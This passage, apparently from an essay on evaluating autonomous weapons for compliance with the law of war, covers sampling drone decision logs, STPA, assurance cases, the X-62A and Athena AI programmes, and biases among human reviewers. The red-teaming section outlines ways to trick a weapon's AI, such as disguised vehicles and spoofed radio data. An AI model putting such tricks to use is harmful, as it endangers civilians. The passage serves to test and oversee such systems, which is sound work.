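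The reviewer will therefore probably report that she found nothing wrong, and she will have done what the army asked. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten violations, she would need to read about 1,300 decisions if she recognised every violation she read, or about 1,600 if she recognised 80% of them.

A sample with no unlawful decisions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the run contained 73 unlawful decisions, about one in twenty random samples of 200 decisions would include none of them. An official who learns that all 200 sampled decisions were lawful can reasonably conclude that the drone breaks the law in fewer than one in ten decisions, but not that it never does.

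The reviewer can do better by reading cases in which the drone's confidence was close to the threshold for firing. Suppose there are 400 such cases among the 5,000 decisions. The table gives the chance that her sample of 200 contains none of the ten unlawful decisions, depending on how many of the ten are among those 400.

| How she picks 200 decisions | Eight of the ten are borderline | None of the ten is borderline |
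|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole run | 66% | 66% |
| All from the 400 borderline decisions | Under 1% | 100% |
| 100 borderline and 100 from the rest | 9% | 80% |

Reviewing only borderline cases works extremely well if the software's errors have low confidence scores, but it misses errors with high scores. A network trained to recognize troop carriers might, for instance, give a high score to every boxy vehicle with tracks. The reviewer can't know beforehand which kind of fault she is looking for, so splitting the sample between borderline cases and others is a reasonable compromise.

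She should also report the random part of the sample separately, because only that part can support an estimate for the whole run. If she finds six violations among 100 suspicious decisions, that doesn't mean the drone breaks the law 6% of the time.

A log is also limited to what the software detected. If the drone destroys a tank without detecting the family sheltering behind it, the entry will record that no civilians were present. The reviewer also needs the original images, and preferably the scenario's list of who was there.

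### Trying to make the weapon fail

In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy. It might disguise a tractor as a tank, hang camouflage netting over an ambulance, or send false data over the drone's radio link. Callahan proposes specialised "red teams" that try to trick military AI into violating the law of war. The reviewer sees the trick and the drone's response, and decides whether the drone must withstand that kind of trick before the army can use it.

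These teams can find faults that thousands of ordinary patrols would never reveal. But they can try only the tricks they think of, and the Department of Defense warns that their assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. Their success rate is also hard to interpret. If a team fools the drone in 30 of 100 attempts, a real enemy might not succeed at the same rate, because the team was looking for weak points and the enemy might be more or less skilled.

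The Department classes adversarial testing mainly as a way to find vulnerabilities and does not include it among the methods that help with ethics. That seems too narrow, since an enemy who can trick the drone into attacking an ambulance has exposed a failure of distinction as well as a security problem.

Boundary testing is more systematic. Software searches a simulation for points where a small change in conditions changes the drone's behaviour. For example, the drone might hold fire on an ambulance at 800 metres in clear air but fire at 870 metres in light haze. The reviewer then decides whether that boundary is acceptable and how large a safety margin the drone needs. She might forbid its use in haze, or require it to get closer before firing.

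The search can miss a fault that is the same everywhere. If the drone fires on ambulances at every distance and in all weather, the software will find no change in behaviour. The search also depends on a realistic simulation. If the simulator renders haze badly, the search will put the boundary in the wrong place.

Testers can also cause failures on purpose, which the Department calls failure path testing. They might cut the patrol drone's radio link just after it has referred a doubtful vehicle to a person. The reviewer has to decide what the drone should do when no answer comes. Holding fire is the obvious choice, but someone has to check that the engineers designed the drone to do that.

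### Analysing the whole system for hazards

Some failures happen even though every part works as its designers intended. The drone may refer a case correctly and the soldier may answer correctly, but the answer may arrive after the drone has stopped waiting for it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems before a test. A team of engineers and users works through four steps:

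1. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss can be anything that matters to the people concerned, so the list can include a dead ambulance crew as well as a crashed drone.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command.

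The third step uses four standard categories, which make it harder to overlook a possibility:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the patrol drone |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The drone does not refer a doubtful vehicle to a person |
| It causes harm when given | The drone fires on an ambulance |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The drone fires before the bus has passed |
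| It lasts too long or not long enough | An order to hold fire expires while a medical convoy is still in the area |

A reviewer sees the diagram and the list of hazards, not a series of the drone's decisions. She decides which hazards require a change to the drone, its procedures or its tests.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how the method was used to prepare for testing the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that neural networks first flew in July 2023. According to the Department of Defense, the team carried out the analysis after the mandatory airworthiness and safety checks and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some procedures for handing control between people and software were ambiguous, and the protection against flying outside safe limits was inadequate. A manoeuvre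 meant to make the handover safe may itself have been unsafe.

This is impressive, but nobody knows how many of the 50 issues another careful review would have found, or how many would have caused an accident. The issues also concerned safe flight rather than lawful attacks. The quality of an analysis depends heavily on who takes part, so a team without a lawyer could easily leave protected vehicles off the list. STPA also does not produce probabilities, so the team may learn that an order to hold fire could expire too soon, but not how often that will happen.

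An analysis made for a test may also rely on safeguards that are absent in war. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) covers a plan to test a neural network flying as wingman to another aircraft. The plan restricts flights to daylight and good visibility, and puts a safety pilot on board as the final safeguard. An army that wants to use the patrol drone at night, with nobody aboard, would have to repeat the analysis without those assumptions.

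### Assurance cases

To build an assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, developers start with a broad claim and divide it until each part is specific enough to support with evidence. Part of one for the patrol drone might look like this:

- **Claim:** In open desert by day, the drone will not attack marked ambulances.
  - **Subclaim:** Its camera can resolve a red cross at 800 metres. *Evidence: measurements on the range.*
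  - **Subclaim:** Its software recognises ambulances of every type in the area. *Evidence: 2,000 simulated encounters with three types.*
  - **Subclaim:** It holds fire whenever it recognises one. *Evidence: inspection of the code and 50 live trials.*

The reviewer decides whether the evidence supports each subclaim, and whether the subclaims together support the main one. She should look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Here, she might ask how many types of ambulance there are in the area. If there are five, the second subclaim is unsupported, even if the results for three of them are good. She might also ask about a cross covered in dust, which none of the subclaims mentions.

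Assurance cases are especially good for finding gaps of this kind because they show where the argument lacks evidence. An ordinary test report would not show that an ambulance was missing from the tests. Assurance cases also show officials which results an approval depends on, so that they know what to reopen if one of those results turns out to be wrong.

However, a reviewer may read the whole case without watching a single encounter, and any error in the scoring rules will carry over into the case, where it will be more persuasive. The developers often write the argument and want it to succeed, so the army should pay somebody else to challenge it. The Department also considers it difficult to decide how much confidence the whole case deserves, because that involves subjective judgements. Even if three subclaims each have fairly good evidence, the whole case may be weaker, because the drone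 may need all three to be true at once.

### Comparing the weapon with people

Armies already test gunners and pilots before letting them use weapons. Human performance standards apply similar benchmarks to a machine. Testers put the patrol drone and trained crews through the same encounters, and a reviewer compares their results and decides whether the drone is good enough for the job. This is the most direct way to carry out Regan and Davidovic's proposal to compare an AI weapon with the alternatives.

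Comparing a drone's score with that of human crews can show that a drone with an impressive score is still worse than the people it would replace, or that one with a disappointing score is better. But the drone and the crews can have equal scores and make very different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly selects 10 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as targets. The crews' mistakes might be spread over vans, tractors and lorries in bad light, while all ten of the drone's might be the same model of ambulance. If the test included only ten ambulances of that model, the drone attacked all of them, and every other drone with the same software would do the same.

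The Department of Defense also warns that standards for human operators may be missing or irrelevant, and that some need an expert to interpret them. An army may know how quickly a crew should hit a moving tank but have no standard for how often a crew may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. The Department was still developing tools for this method in 2025, and does not list it as a way to address ethics.

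### Licensing the weapon task by task

Under task-based certification, an army licenses a system for one task at a time, much as a new pilot might qualify to fly by day before she qualifies to fly at night. The patrol drone could qualify first for empty desert and later for farms and villages.

For each task, the reviewer sees the results of scenarios that represent it and decides whether to grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Refusing is easier than when she had to give a single answer for the whole weapon, because refusing a licence for villages doesn't cancel the programme. The Department also sees an ethical benefit in withholding certification for tasks in which the system has not proved trustworthy. Later testing, and charts of how performance grows, can help a reviewer decide whether to widen the licence.

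Comparing the drone to a trainee is useful but a little misleading. A pilot who qualifies by day brings general knowledge to her first night flight, and she knows what an ambulance is even if no examiner asked her. A reviewer may learn very little from the drone's success in one task about how it will perform in the next. An update can also change how the drone performs a task it has already passed, whereas a trainee remains the same person between lessons.

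Testers can also treat tasks as separate when one can turn into another during combat. A troop carrier that starts in empty desert may drive into a village while the drone is following it. The licence has to specify what happens then, and the software has to detect that the task has changed. A reviewer who examines the two tasks only separately will miss failures that occur in the change from one to the other.

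### The X-62A trials

The US Air Force has had people supervise successive versions of AI software aboard the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. AI agents began flying it in December 2022 under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. By September 2023, they were flying mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, at distances down to 2,000 feet.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the official counts of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* differs, placing all 21 flights before the dogfights.

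Each agent in DARPA's AI dogfighting project went through simulation before it flew. The simulated agents consistently beat human pilots, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team added one before the live dogfights. Engineers sometimes changed the flight software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. They could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off. Before the dogfights, two pilots on board switched between agents to compare them. Safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

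These pilots were well qualified to judge whether the AI flew safely, because they knew how an F-16 should handle and could notice if it came too close to another aircraft or broke a training rule. In *The AI Test Force*, Prince quotes James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that the team held the algorithms to the same rules as human pilots. Valpiani also pointed out that a learned algorithm may respond differently to the same request. A pilot who sees one good manoeuvre therefore can't assume that the next will be as good.

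The Pentagon has described some of the rules as ethical. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the "ethical requirements" included combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. It makes sense to test whether an AI follows them, because one that ignored them could kill someone. But they mostly concern where an aircraft may point its weapons and do not require anyone to decide whether a target is lawful.

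The trials did not test lethal decisions. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the AI received its data directly from the opposing aircraft instead of detecting it with sensors, so it never had to identify what it was facing. The opponent was an American colleague who had agreed to take part. The pilots could catch bad flying, but they had no chance to catch an unlawful attack because the trials included none.

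Later trials of the X-62A, in September 2024, tested Guardrails, a safety module that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within its limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the module passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. Boundary testing with a real aircraft is a convincing way to test a limit that engineers can express in numbers. However, the pilot in these trials was human, and the limits concerned flight rather than the use of weapons.

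In April 2026 an AI agent on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that testers in a parallel programme tested improved rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Like the patrol drone, the AI now had to find its target with a sensor, but finding an aircraft and flying towards it is much easier than deciding whether to destroy it.

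### Athena AI and its evaluators

Athena AI, the Australian program that advises operators on what they must not attack, addresses the legal questions more directly. Its developers included legal and ethical checks from the start. Roberson and colleagues explain that Article 36 reviews usually come late in a purchase, when the design is hard to change.

The project began in 2018 with "improved ethical decision making" as one of its technical measures of success. After the scenarios and workshops that produced its legal framework, the team used a questionnaire called the Data Ethics Canvas to look for problems with its data. Engineers and military staff had to consider what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabelled something.

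They then entered the risks in a matrix, with the action needed for each one, the person responsible and a deadline. The team reviews the matrix at every project milestone and periodically in between. If the patrol drone's developers had a line reading "confuses ambulances with troop carriers", with an engineer's name and a deadline beside it, they would be less likely to forget the problem between versions 2 and 3.

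The developers can also trace each neural network back to its training data, its settings and its results on video not used in training. Operators can see the program's confidence and its estimate of blast damage. A reviewer therefore has much of what she would need to investigate a bad recommendation.

It is less clear how independent the evaluation was. International Weapons Review, an outside adviser, helped the developers build an assurance framework intended to satisfy a legal review, which is different from independently assessing the finished product. A team at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group separately evaluated human factors, or how people use the system, but scientists from the same organisation had also worked on the design. Researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast were meanwhile developing measures based on Australian military ethics doctrine.

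Roberson and colleagues describe this process in detail but do not report what the evaluators found. They expected further testing to provide "a robust review" of the design. Athena AI is a good example of how to bring lawyers and ethicists into development early, but the published case does not show that their involvement led to fewer mistakes.

### Matching the methods to the law

An army should choose its methods according to which rule it is worried the weapon will break. Many methods can look for failures of distinction, because testers usually know what each vehicle is. For proportionality, most methods can only help a reviewer find the hard cases or check who made the judgement.

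| Method | Distinction | Precautions | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed encounters | Strong, if the scenarios include ambiguous and protected vehicles | Strong for timing, such as waiting for a bus | Limited to invented cases with a stated military value |
| Recorded internal states | Strong for finding the label behind a decision | Useful for checking whether the software registered the bus | Useful for checking the harm estimate, but not the limit |
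| Log sampling | Good for common errors, poor for rare ones | Good if the log includes delays and referrals | Useful for finding cases to put to officers |
| Adversarial and boundary testing | Strong for disguises and poor visibility | Useful for finding when a check stops working | Weak, except for errors in estimating harm |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Useful for finding missing information about targets | Strong for late orders and confused handovers | Useful for checking who sets the limit, and what they know |
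| Assurance cases | Strong for exposing untested types of vehicle | Useful for exposing steps that nobody has tested | Useful for exposing a limit that nobody has justified |
| Human performance standards | Useful, if reviewers compare the kinds of error | Useful for comparing how often crews and drones wait | Weak, because experienced officers disagree |
| Task-based certification | Useful for confining the drone to places where it identifies targets well | Useful for requiring a person's approval in some tasks | Useful for keeping the drone away from civilians |

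## How reliable are human reviewers?

Replays, log samples and assurance cases help only if the reviewer can recognise a bad decision. A reviewer who recognises 80% of violations has to read about 300 more decisions in the patrol drone's log than a perfect reviewer to be reasonably sure of finding a violation. The actual rate may be lower than 80%, and nobody appears to have measured it for people who review weapon tests.

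In most of the relevant experiments, people act as operators, deciding whether to shoot or whether to accept a machine's advice. In a few, they judge somebody else's military decision afterwards, which is closer to a reviewer's job. A reviewer has more time than an operator and can watch the recording again, which helps prevent some errors but makes little difference to others.

### Do reviewers agree with each other?

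Suppose two reviewers watch the same 1,000 decisions by the patrol drone, and each flags 20 as unlawful. Only five decisions are on both lists, so the reviewers disagree about 30 of the 35 decisions that at least one of them flagged. They still gave the same rating to 970 of the 1,000 decisions, so the army could report 97% agreement. But two people who each flagged 20 decisions at random would agree about 96% of the time, because both would pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Here it is about 0.23.

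Disagreements about proportionality are the hardest to settle. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. They surveyed 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens (Israel Democracy Institute, *Study Reveals*). Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

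The experts and officers understood the principle, and their answers changed when relevant facts changed. Lay people did worse on this. But neither the experts nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing on an answer. Americans and non-Americans differed considerably, among both academics and officers, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said of the factor that would convert military value into permitted deaths, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be".

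The participants read a description and decided how much harm would be excessive, much as a reviewer does when judging an invented case, though they were not reviewing a weapon test. They were not in combat, so its stress can't explain why they disagreed. Giving reviewers more time would probably not help much.

Disagreement among reviewers is a serious problem for any test that treats a panel's verdict as the correct answer. If 60% of an army's officers would oppose firing on a tank beside a block of flats and 40% would support it, a randomly chosen panel of three will still vote to fire about 35% of the time. With 25 officers, that falls to about 15%. A larger panel makes the verdict more consistent, but officers from another army might consistently reach the opposite one.

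The philosophical article *In Bello Proportionality* concludes from the experiment that experts may be unable to give practical guidance on such dilemmas. That seems right for cases in the middle range, but some cases are easy. A Chatham House report quoted by Just Security gives the example of bombing a single fuel tanker in the middle of a densely populated city, which would clearly be excessive. Testers can include cases like this in the answer key.

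*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics, found that judgements of proportionality respond to relevant facts. Reviewers who disagree about how many deaths are too many may therefore still agree about which of two attacks is harder to justify. Testers could run the same scenario twice, adding ten civilians the second time. If the drone holds fire the first time but shoots the second time, reviewers can tell that something is wrong without agreeing on an exact limit for civilian deaths.

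A common proposal for dealing with disagreement is a mixed panel of lawyers, officers and perhaps allied officers. The 2020 results suggest that such a panel would reveal differences that a panel of similar people would hide, but they do not show that its majority verdict would be more correct. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the results that the focus should instead be on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. Reviewers of the drone would then check whether it looked for people in the flats and referred the case when it should have, which they can judge more consistently than the number of deaths.

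### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead knowledgeable people to make even obvious errors. A test reviewer risks this bias whenever she opens a recording that software has already marked "lawful", or sees that the drone's confidence score was 93%.

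The most alarming results come from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 people in a university laboratory and the other with 423 people online. The participants acted as operators:

1. A participant saw eight grey images of places for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image marked enemies or civilians.
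2. One image came back without its symbol. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried, and rate their confidence.
3. A robot gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were in fact random.
4. The participant could change their answer, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In the first experiment, 72% of their initial answers were right, but only 54% of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed. In the second, the figures were 65% and 41%, and the latter is below the 50% expected from guessing. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was not evidence that they were right.

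The main difficulty for Holbrook's participants was that they could no longer see the evidence. A short deadline didn't cause their deference, since the final image stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted. A reviewer with a clear recording can go back and look for the red cross, so she should be much less likely to defer. But if the image is too blurred to settle the matter, or she has only a line in a log, she is in nearly the same position as the participants. A robot that displayed its opinion in a text box changed people's minds nearly as often as a talking humanoid, so plain scoring software could have a similar effect.

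An Australian experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggests the opposite. It tested 81 trainee officers, again as operators. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person appeared near friendly soldiers, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a phone or camera. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of Athena AI, and some of these labels were wrong.

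The labels made no detectable difference, whether they were right or wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a fuller account of the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits this finding to fairly simple situations in which people are confident in what they see. An experiment with 81 people could also miss a small effect. Still, the finding is consistent with Holbrook's first experiment, in which initial confidence averaged 49% among participants who gave in to the robot and 66% among those who resisted it. People seem to defer to a machine mainly when they are unsure, which is also when a reviewer's own judgement is most needed.

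### Does experience protect people from automation bias?

Reviewers who know a little about AI may be less reliable than those who know nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

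This study is large, but it measured willingness to switch, whether or not the advice was right. Participants also did barely better than guessing in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five rounds with two options each, and someone who is guessing may be wise to take advice. Only 25 people answered both of the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly, so the experiment gives little information about experts.

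Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets training to be officers at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the researchers estimate that the public followed wrong AI advice 18% of the time and the cadets 8%.

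The study can't establish whether the cadets' training, which includes AI, explains their better results. West Point selects its students, and the cadets did much better than the public in the practice rounds, with 77% correct against 52%. The estimates adjust for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex, but the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and none was an experienced officer.

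Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to use because it seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer. But a reviewer can also wrongly reject correct advice, for example by dismissing a correct warning from the scoring software as another false alarm.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they were told that it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, since a well-tested system usually deserves more trust. But in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the label gave the cadets no useful information. A test reviewer could make the same mistake by checking version 4 of the patrol drone's software less carefully because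 version 3 passed so many tests. Her job is to find out whether the software deserves its reputation, so she should not use that reputation as evidence.

Attitudes to AI are not a reliable basis for choosing reviewers. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people judged whether faces were real or synthetic. Those with a positive view of AI seemed more likely to be misled by it. But among the cadets and their civilian counterparts, beliefs about AI did not significantly predict who followed bad advice.

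The more promising remedy is blind rating. The reviewer sees the drone's images, but its label, its action and any software score stay hidden until she has recorded her own judgement, so she can't defer to them. The army must also keep that first judgement. Participants in the Holbrook and West Point experiments all gave their own answer before they received advice, and many still abandoned it. If a reviewer changes her mind after seeing the score, the file should contain both answers and her reason. No experiment seems to have tried blind rating with weapons reviewers. It also takes longer than checking the software's marks, so it may be practical only for a sample.

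### Missing rare errors

Even a skeptical reviewer can get bored. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they started missing more of them. Mackworth was interested in radar operators, but a reviewer in her third hour of watching empty desert is doing similar work, although she can take breaks, which a radar operator on watch often can't.

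People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if nobody hurries them, and breaks do not solve this. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed the effect of rarity in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did, partly because they gave up looking sooner. They were neither operators nor weapons reviewers, but the result probably applies well to both because it doesn't depend on danger or a deadline. If 10 of the drone's 5,000 decisions are unlawful, violations are even rarer than the tools were.

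A second reviewer can catch the first one's lapses but can't correct for faults in the material they both receive. If each reviewer misses 20% of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But if half of each reviewer's misses are cases that nobody could spot, because the recording does not show the bus, both will miss about 11%. A third reviewer would only reduce this to about 10%.

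Testers can counter the rarity of violations by mixing recordings of known violations in with the test recordings, without telling the reviewer which are planted. Airport screening software does something similar when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misses, and most failed. Misses fell when people had short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. Planted violations may therefore work better if reviewers also get prompt feedback.

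Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many errors a reviewer catches. If she finds 14 of 20, she is catching about 70%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from 46% to 88%. If she also found seven real violations, there were probably about ten in total. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, so a reviewer could find every planted error and still miss a kind the testers had not anticipated.

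### Screens and explanations

Reviewers can also misread a screen that contains the right information. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying 290 people. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of a crew under extreme stress rejecting correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system. The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The investigators recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large displays that senior officers watched.

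The crew were operators with minutes to act. A reviewer would have had more time to check the altitude, but she would first have to suspect that it mattered. The way a recording is displayed can hide such details. A drone's replay screen might draw a thick box around each vehicle and print "troop carrier" across it. The box could cover the red cross, and the reason the drone held fire might be in a menu she never opens. The army can cheaply test how the display affects reviewers by giving two groups the same recordings on different screens and comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

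Explaining how a system works can make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Participants who saw how the model calculated its prices were less able to notice its large mistakes than those who saw only the result, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were ordinary people using advice, and an engineer who had a week to audit a drone's records might do better.

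Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of research on automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reached a similar conclusion. It found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs make people think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently.

This suggests showing the reviewer the patrol drone's explanation only after she has judged the images. She could then use it to predict what the drone will do in a slightly different case. If the recorded explanation is that the drone held fire because someone was walking nearby, she can ask for the scene to be rerun without the pedestrian and see whether the drone fires on the ambulance. This checks the explanation against the drone's behaviour, so she does not have to rely on how convincing it sounds.

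### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Reviewers often know how an encounter ended, which can bias their judgment. Hindsight bias can lead them to think the outcome was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias can lead them to judge a decision by its result, even if the result was due to luck. Both conflict with the legal standard, under which the outcome of an attack is irrelevant.

Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, studied people judging military decisions afterwards, which is closer to test review than experiments on operators are. Furze (2019), in *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, explains that they wrote three cases, one inspired by a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan. German forces had called in the strike on two stolen fuel trucks, and up to 142 people died, most of them civilians.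 All participants received the same facts about each decision, but some learned that civilians had died and others that none had.

In Broude and Levy's study, most participants were more likely to call an attack unlawful if civilians had died. The participants were students in Melbourne, Israeli students with and without field combat experience, and Australian officers. All four groups showed this outcome bias, but the Israeli students with combat experience showed the least, and the officers also showed relatively little. Broude and Levy suggest that people with operational experience may be less prone to it than legal experts. Participants judged written cases about human commanders, so it is uncertain how large the bias would be in someone watching a drone's recordings.

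Experience does not remove outcome bias. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) reports on a study in which experienced pilots judged decisions in simulated flights more harshly if the flights ended badly. This matters for trials like those of the X-62A, in which pilots judge how well an AI flies.

Outcome bias could easily make reviewers of weapon tests too lenient, because tests are designed to end without harm. Suppose a drone fires at a tank while a simulated bus is approaching, and the bus happens to stop at a junction. The reviewer sees a destroyed tank and an undamaged bus, so she may well approve a decision that would have killed 30 people if the bus had kept going.

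The simplest way to reduce hindsight bias is to stop the recording at the moment of decision and ask reviewers for a judgement before showing them the rest. Broude and Levy's participants judged differently because they had learned different outcomes, so withholding the outcome removes the cause. Telling people to beware of hindsight is much less effective, though it may help if they are told before they hear the evidence, as it has in simulated legal cases. Inbar Levy has also suggested that investigators could learn what field conditions are like, perhaps through virtual reality, but she warns that experienced people can be overconfident.

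After the reviewer has recorded her judgement, she should see the outcome. If the drone's software estimated no civilian deaths and there were 12, the way it estimates harm needs attention, even if the decision was reasonable given the information available at the time.

### When reviewers cannot say no

A reviewer may recognise a fault and still not report it. There is little direct evidence about this in weapon testing, but civil aviation offers a close comparison. The US aviation regulator let some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf while Boeing was trying to get the 737 MAX into service. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House transportation committee, 2020) cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the respondents in this role had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

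The survey measured what people felt, so it can't show how many faults they let through. But like many weapons reviewers, these employees were assessing a product that powerful people wanted by a certain date. A reviewer of the patrol drone may know that the army has promised it to a brigade by spring, and that her next job depends on somebody who made that promise. Even with plenty of time to watch each recording, she is still under pressure from the programme's deadline.

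A reviewer may also depend on the manufacturer for her evidence. If the company chooses which 200 recordings of a drone she sees, she can judge all of them correctly and still learn almost nothing about the drone's worst decisions. Blind rating and larger panels do not fix this selection problem. She needs the complete log, the right to choose her own sample, and some test scenarios that the company has not seen. Putting reviewers in a separate office with its own budget would protect their jobs, but the office would still need access to the data.

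Recording dissent is an easy precaution. If two of seven reviewers think a drone is unsafe near roads, the officials who approve it should read their reasons as well as the majority's conclusion. However, the House committee found that managers at the aviation regulator had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The managers already knew about the objections, so writing them down would not have been enough. A stronger rule would require the official to answer each objection in writing before approving the weapon, though no experiment seems to have tested whether this changes decisions.

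Senior officials who can refuse to field a weapon may never watch the test recordings, and the reviewers who do watch them usually have the least power to act on them. An army could address this by letting the review team suspend testing of a version until a named official has watched the disputed encounters and decided whether to resume it.

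## Which failures escape both tests and reviewers?

Even a reviewer who recognises every bad decision and has the power to stop the programme can judge only what happens in the tests. A failure might not appear in them for four main reasons, some of which are much easier to foresee than others.

| Why the failure stays hidden | Example for the patrol drone | Could a careful reviewer foresee it? |
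|---|---|---|
| It is rare | The drone fires on one civilian vehicle in 50,000 | She can calculate how rare a failure the tests could miss, but not what it will be |
| Nobody tested the conditions | The drone passes its trials in summer and then meets snow | Often, if she compares the trials with the planned use |
| An enemy causes it | Enemy soldiers paint red crosses on their tanks | She can foresee many kinds of trick, but not every trick |
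| People and systems combine badly | A soldier arms the drone as a precaution, and it fires at once | Often, if she studies how people will use the whole system |

Real accidents usually have more than one of these causes.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the patrol drone meets a series of vehicles that it should leave alone, and never fires on one. Its true error rate could still be above zero. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how far above:

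1. Let *p* be the chance that the drone wrongly fires in any one encounter. The chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. Find the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

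After *n* trials without an error, testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 error-free trials. If the drone makes one error, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

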